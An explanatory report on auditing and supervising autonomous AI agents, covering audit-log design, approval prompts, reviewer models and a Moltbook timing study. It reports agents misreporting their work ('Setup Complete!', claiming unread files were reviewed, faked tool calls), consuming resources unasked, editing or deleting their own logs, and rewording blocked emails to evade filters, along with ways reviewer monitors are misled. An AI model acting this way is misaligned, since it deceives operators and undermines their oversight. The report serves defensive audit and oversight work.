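A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts that had no stopping condition and replied "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources, but it left the two scripts running.

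In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, then stopped by themselves. In the first version of *Agents of Chaos*, from late February, the team wrote that the exchange lasted at least nine days and ended when the operator stepped in. The team had set up and watched the test, but overstated its length by a factor of about two hundred. The project website reproduces messages in which the team planned to check its paper against the logs, which is probably how the team found the mistake.

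Doug and Mira also used up storage without telling anyone. A researcher asked each to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and after the tenth the email server could no longer handle the load. The operator knew what was happening only because he was measuring storage for the test.

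### Cases where the agents behaved well

The same agents refused many harmful requests. Ash decoded a disguised message, recognised it as an attempt to spread harmful instructions to other agents, and declined to publish it. It also rejected more than 14 attempts to use fake system settings and similar tricks to convince it that its safety rules no longer applied. It refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher insisted nobody would be hurt. Jarvis had already handed over an email containing a bank account number, but it refused to alter the stored copy.

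Doug and Mira both correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their operator and to have lost his accounts to an impostor. But their check was flawed, because they messaged the operator's Discord account, one of the accounts the sender said the impostor had taken.

### What the design supports

The researchers wanted to find out whether such failures occur, and one well-documented example is enough to establish that. Their results can't be used to estimate how often the failures occur, which they didn't try to do, because the testers were trying to cause failures and the team didn't report every unsuccessful attempt. Several people failed to impersonate Ash's operator before one succeeded. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people away from the channels an agent listens to. An operator who follows that advice should see fewer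 of these problems, while one whose agent reads a public feed all day might see different ones.

Two later studies counted false reports by coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 percent). Of 339 claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, 235 overstated what the work had achieved, and only 13 misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". A false report is harder to spot when the agent has done much of the work, because an operator who checks only that part will find it true.

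Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a simpler test. They asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the transcripts to see which files each agent had opened. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80 percent of those runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. A company's more capable models were no more honest about this than its less capable ones. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the faults planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

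These rates come from coding and file review, and Smyth and colleagues chose long, demanding tasks because shorter ones didn't reliably produce the problem. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents that post on social networks. Even without an exact rate, an operator can use an agent's summary to decide where to look. But the summary is not evidence of what the agent did, because the model writes it the same way it writes a post, and nothing forces it to match the tool calls.

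### What an audit record should contain

The evidence has to come from software that records events as they happen. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives what such a record must contain from the verdict an investigator wants to reach, written as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection against altering the record. If any of the five is missing, the verdict is incomplete or can't be trusted.

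For an agent that posts and acts through APIs, this means keeping seven things for every run.

| Part of the record | What to store | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The schedule, message or event that started the run, and the time | Whether a person started it |
| Files loaded | The name, version and text of each configuration, skill and memory file | Which rules the agent had at the time |
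| Content read | A copy of the posts, emails and pages it fetched | Whether a stranger's text supplied a claim or an instruction |
| Tool calls and results | Full requests and replies, including errors, retries and blocked attempts | What the agent did |
| Messages sent | The exact text and recipient, including the report to the operator | What others saw, and whether the report was true |
| Human instructions | Messages, approvals, refusals and corrections, and who gave them | Whether a person ordered or allowed the action |
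| Changes to memory | The text before and after, and the run that changed it | Where a later claim came from |

Recent proposals agree on most of this list. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes the agent's permissions and settings at the start of a run and every human approval or override, though it illustrates the framework with an example and doesn't test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This reasoning may help explain a choice, but the model writes it too, so an investigator should check it against the tool calls like any other account.

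Logging more events can't make up for missing fields. Nian and colleagues point out that checking a rule against a record has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. If a person must approve every email and the log doesn't store approvals, nobody can tell whether the agent complied, however many entries the log holds. Leaving out blocked attempts and retries causes a similar problem. Suppose a filter stops an agent's email, and the agent rewords it and gets it approved. A log that holds only the second version doesn't show that the agent was trying to get around a block.

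### Tracing a complaint

Suppose a keen gardener has an agent that reads and posts on a gardening forum every half hour. A plant nursery complains that one of its posts accused the business of selling diseased box hedges. The gardener asks the agent about it, and it replies that it shared a plant-health warning from a reliable source. A summary of the run, with the full texts stored separately, looks like this:

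```
run 4127    12 Nov, 14:00   trigger: schedule "forum-check"
loaded      AGENTS.md v12, SOUL.md v3, MEMORY.md v88, forum skill v5
human       no messages or approvals in this run
read        25 forum posts (saved copy 4127-a)
tool call   create post: accepted as post 90331
sent        to operator: "Forum checked. Shared a plant-health tip."
memory      no change
```

1. **Find the run.** The nursery gives the number of the post. The forum returned that number when it accepted the post, so a search of the tool calls leads to run 4127. The text saved with the call matches what the nursery saw.
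2. **Look for a human instruction.** The schedule started the run, and nobody sent a message during it. An earlier instruction could still have had an effect, so the gardener also searches the previous weeks and finds only a request to post more often.
3. **Look for the claim in what the agent read.** None of the 25 posts mentions the nursery. The claim must have come from a file or from the model itself.
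4. **Check the files.** Version 88 of MEMORY.md contains the line "Nursery's box plants carry blight". The memory log shows that the agent added it during run 3702, on November 3.
5. **Go back to the earlier run.** The saved feed from run 3702 includes a post by a stranger asking whether anyone else had had trouble with box plants from this nursery. The agent had turned a question into a fact and saved it without a source.
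6. **Check the rules.** Version 12 of AGENTS.md told the agent not to criticise a business without linking to a source. The post has no link, so the agent broke a rule that it had loaded.

The gardener can now delete the post, correct the memory line, and search for other runs that loaded that line and published something. The nursery can learn how the accusation arose and that nobody ordered it, although the gardener let the agent publish without approval. If the record had named AGENTS.md without its version, nobody could have ruled out that the gardener added the rule after the complaint. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh had neither dated copies of SOUL.md nor the operator's messages, so he could not have gone past the second step.

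### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

OpenClaw agents keep daily logs among their memory files, but they can edit them. A researcher complained that the agent Ash had named him in a public post, and under pressure from him Ash removed names and other details from its long-term memory and daily logs. In another case, a researcher posing as the operator got Ash to delete all its memory and configuration files, including its records of dealings with people. An investigator who relied on those files would have lost the evidence.

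The study's own evidence has a mild version of this weakness. Doug and Mira prepared cleaned-up, redacted copies of their session logs for the team, which used them in building the website. There is no sign that they left out anything important, but an independent investigator would want the originals. Smyth and colleagues report a deliberate case, in which the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from one incident involving OpenAI's agents.

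OpenClaw's session transcript is more complete than the daily logs, but an agent with an unrestricted command line, like the six in the study, might be able to alter it too. Sending each event to a separate machine or account as it happens is safer. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes such a design, in which the agents' software sends events to an isolated log that the agents can neither read nor change. The US standards agency NIST has also called for logs that resist tampering by agents, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

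Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, the software only allows new entries. At the third, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint computed from its text, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At the highest, the software also signs entries with a secret key, and an outsider can check them without trusting the system that produced them. The last two levels still depend on where the file and the key are stored, because an agent that can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash, and one that can use the key can sign a false entry.

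None of this protects the record from the operator, who also controls the separate machine. An operator who wants to convince a stranger that the record is unaltered could regularly deposit the latest hash with a third party, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the contents. Neither the agent nor the operator can alter a model vendor's logs, but those logs don't cover everything that happens after a tool call.

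### Cost, volume and privacy

Recording an agent's tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each call against a set of rules and writes a signed record of it. They measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. They haven't yet used Aegis for a complete audit, from complaint to verdict, and no independent group has repeated their measurements.

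A program like Aegis also records only the calls that pass through it. It would have logged the commands that started Ash's two background scripts, but nothing the scripts did afterwards. To cover such activity, an operator also needs a log from the operating system or the network, or has to stop the agent from leaving programs running.

Storage is manageable for one agent. If each run produced 200 kilobytes of text, an agent that woke every half hour would add nearly 10 megabytes a day, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Most of that would be repeated copies of the same configuration files, so the software can store each version once and refer to it by its hash.

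Reading the record is harder, since nobody will go through 48 runs a day. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* proposes a filter that uses little compute and applies fixed rules to find suspicious sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. A language model then examines only the runs the filter flags. Yang and colleagues built a tool that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. An operator could use it to decide which summaries to check by hand, though it would still miss about one bad claim in eight.

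The most serious objection to keeping a complete record is privacy, because the record contains everything the agent has read. The bookkeeper's record would include her hospital appointments, and an email agent's record would include messages from people who never agreed to being logged. Anyone who broke into such a record would find all of this in one place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends removing or encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can read the record and for what purpose, and setting a deletion date.

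These measures can also destroy evidence. If the software had automatically removed business names from the gardener's record, the search for the nursery would have found nothing. Encryption is better here because the operator can decrypt one run when a complaint arrives and leave the rest encrypted. Nian and colleagues accept that comprehensive logging can conflict with laws that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, and they don't claim to know which privacy measures would leave a record good enough for an audit.

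Deletion dates need particular care when an agent has a long memory. The stranger's question about the nursery was nine days old when the agent turned it into an accusation. If the gardener had deleted saved feeds after a week, he or she could have traced the accusation only as far as an unexplained line in MEMORY.md.

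## Approval prompts: how closely people supervise agents

An approval prompt can stop a harmful post before it is published, but only if the reviewer reads the post carefully. The best evidence of how people treat these prompts comes from coding agents, because their vendors can count every approval, refusal and interruption.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to run agents they have built or installed themselves. Most unattended agents are in the second group. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but had no reliable way to link API requests into sessions. It could therefore examine each API call and its context, but not what the agent did next or whether a person later read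 the result.

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

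The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that the rise in interruptions is small. Not all interruptions are oversight. About 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily reflect growing trust, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time and some users may simply have found the setting that stopped it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

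Anthropic reports that 80 percent of tool calls through its API came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring approval. In 73 percent, a human appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

Claude made all these judgements, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Where staff could check Claude's work, it was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. Claude sometimes made this error when the agent was only analysing text that a person had written. An agent on a social network has a context full of such text, so the error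 may be worse there.

The sample also counts calls rather than agents. A coding agent that edits hundreds of files counts for far more than an agent that posts every half hour, and software engineering made up nearly half of all calls. The closest match to a heartbeat agent is a group of calls that monitored computer systems "during heartbeat checks". Claude gave this group an average of 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, but checking whether a server is running is much safer than posting in public. The study does not estimate how many unattended agents have a person read their posts before they are published.

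### How carefully people read prompts

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to read.

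In another Anthropic test, a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so real users may refuse more often. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, real users would have to refuse several times as often for the result to be reassuring.

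The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run. Looking at a request for longer does little to help a user who can't judge it from what is on the screen.

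### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that bad prompt design is only part of the problem. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can follow, and the person has to judge them while doing their own work. Since nearly every request is harmless, approving becomes automatic. The person also does less of the underlying work, and gradually loses the skill and the grasp of the situation needed to notice the rare bad request. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer", their version of what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, when writing about human operators of automated systems.

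They add that tired users' approvals could make the next model harder to supervise. If a vendor treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its models on them, the training rewards whatever a tired user finds easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that skips the difficulties.

Their paper is a position paper with no new experiment. Anthropic's test supports the claim about fatigue within a session, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from older automation and from chatbots. The training loop is a plausible danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

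Anthropic had already replied in February that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats Anthropic's reading of the data, that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. This argument has some merit, since a programmer who lets an agent work for ten minutes and then reads the changes may well catch more problems than one who clicks through 40 prompts.

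However, people can step in at the right moment only if they follow the work closely enough to recognise it, and a survey of 203 developers casts doubt on whether they do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 57 percent watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the results can't establish cause and effect.

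### When nobody is present

All of Anthropic's interruption figures come from interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard. Someone can interrupt an agent only if they see what it is doing before it finishes. A heartbeat run on Moltbook may start at three in the morning and last a few minutes. By Anthropic's test, a sleeping operator is not in a position to intervene when it matters, because the post is public before they wake up.

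Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are a useful form of oversight, but like approval prompts, they need somebody to answer, and MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to respond without asking.

Anthropic acknowledges that code is also unusually practical to supervise from a distance, because a programmer can test it and compare versions before releasing it. An operator can't run a test to find out whether a post is fair to the person it describes.

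The reply to Mitchell and colleagues therefore works to the extent that people actually watch the agent. If the agent is unattended, something must either hold the action until a person returns or check it in that person's place. The compliance tests showed that written rules in a configuration file do neither.

### Asking less often, or later

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or public. If Anthropic's estimate is right, prompting only for irreversible actions would interrupt people on fewer than one tool call in a hundred. The rule suits an agent that mostly reads and occasionally sends an email. An agent whose main job is posting would still need approval for every post, although it could read and vote without it.

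People don't necessarily pay more attention when an agent asks for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. A second relied on a model to review each action. A third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

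The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than requiring approval for every action did, and 14.5 points less than the model did. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompt appeared. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, so a rule of "never" would have protected them better than "ask". Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the agent was already under control, but the three set-ups differed in too many ways to tell.

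Another option is for a program to hold the agent's posts as drafts, which the operator reads together at a convenient time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this batch review because a person can judge related actions side by side. Ten posts in a row about the same business, for instance, would look odd in a list, though each might pass on its own. Holding drafts delays posts, which matters on a site where the first comment typically arrives within a minute.

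One principle of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents automatically on software projects, is to "stage and vet all writes", according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). The agent has read-only access, so it must submit a request to post anything. An automatic job first looks for leaked secrets and signs of prompt injection. A separate job with write permission then carries out the request, as GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains. A "staged mode" shows what the agent would have done without doing it. None of these steps requires human approval by default. GitHub warns that configured outputs may publish content or even merge code automatically, so an operator who wants to read drafts first must set that up.

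Limits on volume and spending work without human attention. GitHub lets an agent create one issue per run unless the operator raises the number, and GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a setting that stops a workflow altogether after a set time, such as 48 hours. An agent also stops when its prepaid balance with the model vendor runs out. Such limits would have contained Ash's endless background scripts or a flood of spam, but they would not have helped Shambaugh, who was harmed by a single post.

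### A second model as the reviewer

Several companies now let a second model examine an agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026 and extended it to most of its Claude apps starting in late October.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Actions that can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. For other actions, a reviewer model first makes a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons at more length. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the material the agent has read so that hidden instructions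 can't reach the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

OpenAI's version is called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The second model examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. The coding company Cursor has a similar feature, and *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that about 7 percent of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption.

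| Product | Share of actions the reviewer stops | Share of dangerous test actions it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions (early 2026) | 89% of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers |
| Codex (OpenAI) | About 1% of those reviewed | 90.3% of invented cases of an agent going too far |
| Cursor | About 4% of those reviewed | Not published |

The companies tested their own products on different material, so the table can't be used to rank them. The comparison with people is more informative, because Anthropic's reviewer and the human testers judged the same commands. The reviewer caught 800 commands that a person had approved, while people caught six that it had allowed. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action did slightly better than the model, blocking about six percentage points more unwanted behaviour, but they faced only 18 requests, each described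 in ordinary language.

The early version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised. It usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. This weakness matters more when an agent runs unattended on a schedule, because the user's message may be a standing instruction to engage with the platform, which could pass as consent to almost any post. A reviewer like Anthropic's might still detect the medical details in the bookkeeper's post. It would be unlikely to detect that the gardener's agent had turned a question about a nursery into an accusation, because it wouldn't have access to the forum post the claim came from.

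Trębacz and colleagues warn that their testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### The arithmetic of 50 posts a day

Suppose an agent publishes 50 posts and comments a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. If each needs approval, the operator gets a request about every 29 minutes while awake and finds about 17 waiting after eight hours' sleep. Suppose also that the operator takes a minute to review each item and that one item in 50 would do harm. Over 30 days, the agent writes 1,500 items, 30 of them harmful.

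The number of harmful items the operator stops is 30 × the share read × the share of harmful items the operator recognises. The table compares a careful reader, who recognises 80 percent, with one who recognises 13.6 percent, the same share as Anthropic's testers. The calculation assumes the operator picks items at random and reads them before publication.

| Share read | Items a day | Minutes a day | Stopped in 30 days, careful reader | Stopped in 30 days, reader like the testers |
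|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 24 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A careful operator who reads a fifth of the items stops slightly more harm than an inattentive one who reviews them all, and takes a fifth of the time. People probably judge posts about their own lives better than the testers judged commands, so most operators' results will likely fall between the two columns.

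Operators catch fewer harmful items when they let the work build up. An operator who leaves a week's 350 items until Sunday has nearly six hours of reading to do. If that person recognises 17 percent of harmful items among the first 50 and 5 percent after that, as the testers did, they will stop about one harmful item every two weeks. If they instead read 50 items a day and recognised 17 percent of the harmful ones, they would stop more than one a week.

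Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates the same effect. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of requests, then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer and an automatic filter together let through 57 percent of dangerous actions when the filter sent every action to the reviewer, and 42 percent when it sent only 64 percent of them. The result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and the test actions were deliberately difficult, so the percentages mean little outside the simulation. But it shows that an extra request can make review less reliable even when someone answers it. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one dangerous request among many routine ones.

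A second model that recognised 80 percent of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless ones would send the operator about three items a day. A careful operator would then stop 19 of the 30 harmful items in about three minutes a day, compared with 24 in 50 minutes a day without the second model. If the model blocked everything it flagged without asking the operator, it would stop 24 harmful items, but it would also block about 59 harmless posts a month. These rates are assumptions, because none of the three companies has published any for social media posts.

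Random checks are still worth doing alongside the filter, mainly to find out whether there is a problem. If 2 percent of items are harmful, checking five random items a day gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful item within 30 days (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), and checking one a day gives a 45 percent chance. An operator who finds one can then read more or pause the agent.

### OpenClaw's current settings

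OpenClaw offers all the main choices. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for commands on the operator's machine. "Deny" blocks them all, "allowlist" runs only those on an approved list, and "ask" sends anything else to a person. "Auto" sends it to a second model first, and "full" runs everything without asking. OpenClaw recommends "auto" for coding agents, but its default corresponds to "full". This command turns on human approval:

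```
openclaw config set tools.exec.mode ask
```

In "ask" mode, the operator can add the command that reads the feed to the approved list, with a pattern its arguments must match, so that only posting triggers an approval request. The pattern has to be exact because a loose one would also allow posts without approval.

What "Always allow" covers depends on how the agent posts. For a command in a scheduled job, OpenClaw ties the permission to the command's exact text, so changing one character triggers a new request. If the command includes the text of the post, each new post needs its own approval. For some agents that run on OpenAI's Codex and post through a connected tool, "Always allow" covers that tool whatever the content. An operator who chose it for one post would also approve all later ones, perhaps without realising it.

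The request may also be unclear. OpenClaw can label an action as a public post and name its destination, but only if the software making the request supplies this information. Otherwise the operator sees a command with the post somewhere inside it.

Approval requests from scheduled jobs appear only in OpenClaw's own apps and control page, or in other software built to receive them, so an operator who follows the agent on a chat channel such as Telegram won't see them there. If no such app is connected or a request times out, OpenClaw refuses the command by default, and it doesn't save the post as a draft. An operator who wants to review overnight posts in the morning has to have the agent write them to a folder, then use a separate program to publish the approved ones.

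## Telling human steering from scheduled posting on Moltbook

Only the operator sees an approval prompt. Other readers of a Moltbook post see the text, the account and the time, and can't tell whether the agent posted during a scheduled check or because its operator had just told it to. If people told their agents to write the most alarming posts, those posts are poor evidence of what unattended agents do. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing.

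### Measuring how regular an agent is

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, started with the heartbeat, an agent's scheduled check of the site. In January, Moltbook asked agents to leave at least four hours between checks, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. People prompt agents whenever they feel like it, which makes the gaps between posts uneven.

Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from the mean. Dividing by the mean lets a researcher compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

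Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.9 hours. The mean is 4 hours, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.06. Dividing that by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.12 hours, so the coefficient is 0.12 / 4 = 0.03. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but the squared differences add up to 161.4, the standard deviation is 6.35 hours and the coefficient is 1.6. Both agents published five posts in 16 hours. (A common variant of the formula divides by three here instead of four, which gives 0.04 and 1.8.)

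Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent, one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting, and anything in between as unclear.

### The results, and where 54 percent comes from

Li published two versions of the paper within a week, with quite different results.

| | February 7 | February 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed for classification | 3 | 5 |
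| Authors classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Leaned autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Leaned human | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The study's often-quoted figure of 54 percent comes from its second version. It is probably the source of Shambaugh's remark that a Tsinghua study attributed about half of Moltbook's activity to humans posing as bots. But the figure is a share of accounts with at least five posts, not of activity. The 5,387 irregular accounts were about 10 percent of all the agents in the data. Li calls these accounts "human-influenced", a term that covers operators who ask a real agent to post something as well as people posing as bots.

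Li attributes the rise from 36.8 to 54.8 percent to a longer observation period and leaving out comment times. Raising the minimum from three posts to five probably contributed too, because we can learn very little from three posts.

An author with three posts has only two gaps between posts. However much those gaps differ, the coefficient can't exceed 1 with the formula in the examples above, or about 1.4 with the variant. Such an author could never count as human-influenced under the first formula, and to count under the variant, the longer gap would have to be almost six times the shorter one. The paper doesn't specify which formula Li used, and the two software libraries it names have different defaults.

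Short records also make random posting look regular. An author who posts at completely random times has a coefficient of 1 in the long run. With only two gaps between posts, the same author would score below 0.5, and so count as autonomous, 50 percent of the time under the first formula and 35 percent under the variant. Such short records are normal on Moltbook, where the median agent posted three times in two months, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*.

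With five posts, the limits rise to about 1.7 and 2, which is an improvement, but four gaps are still a small sample.

### The breach and the restart

A few days after Moltbook opened, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database without logging in. The database contained agents' API keys and linked about 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per account.

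That ratio describes registrations, which anyone could inflate with a simple script, and most registered agents had never written anything. Li's first data set had 18,651 owner accounts on X for 22,020 agents, which suggests that most agents that did post had their own owner account. But one person can open several X accounts, and 31 percent of the owner accounts had no followers.

The leaked keys make timing harder to interpret, because an odd post in an otherwise regular record might have come from a stranger.

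Li used the breach as a natural experiment. Moltbook went offline, and when it returned on February 3, operators had to log their agents in again, so Li expected closely supervised agents to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

This is some evidence that irregular agents had more attentive operators. But every agent needed a person to log it in, and that person could then have left it to run on its schedule. An early return therefore doesn't show who chose the agent's posts.

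The outage may also have created part of the result. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for two days before a 44-hour outage and two days after it, the one long gap would raise its coefficient from 0 to 1.4, well into the human range. Li's description of the calculation doesn't mention removing that gap. Early returners who had posted before the outage would all have had such a gap, while authors who posted only before or only after the outage would not.

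The length of Moltbook's outage is unclear. Li describes a 44-hour outage but gives start and end times 68 hours apart. A start on February 1, the date in the paper's introduction, would fit 44 hours. But Li also counts 101 comments by four accounts on February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a post from the same day, and *Form Without Function* reports a spike in activity then. Moltbook seems to have been at least partly working that day, in which case the experiment had no clearly defined starting point.

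The second version of the paper introduces a contradiction about which agents returned first. Li again reports that irregular agents did, but also explains a high share of regular agents between February 3 and 6 (47.9 percent) by saying that they needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before operators did. The two percentages cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations conflict. Li also kept the 36.9 percent comparison figure after the new classification raised the overall share to 54.8 percent.

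These problems matter more because the paper's other supporting evidence disappeared. In the first version, irregular agents were more likely to have owners with no followers (28.5 percent of the most irregular group, against 18.3 percent of the most regular) and wrote more promotional text. With more data and a revised method, neither was significantly associated with timing. Li acknowledged this and used the restart as the main validation of the method.

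### Who started the viral episodes

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. For each of six such episodes, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing related keywords, then looked up the timing of its author's posts.

| Episode | Timing of the first author | Li's final verdict | Fall in share after the restart |
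|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | Human | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular | Human | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular | Human | 2.5-fold |
| Anti-human manifestos | Unclear (0.88) | Human | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts | Suggested by Moltbook | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Too few posts | Unclear | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that no viral episode began with a clearly autonomous agent. The table shows none, but only four of its six authors had enough posts to classify. If four authors were picked at random, the chance that none of them leaned autonomous would be 29 percent with the first version's data and 51 percent with the second's. So the result is about what we would expect if timing had nothing to do with who starts a viral episode.

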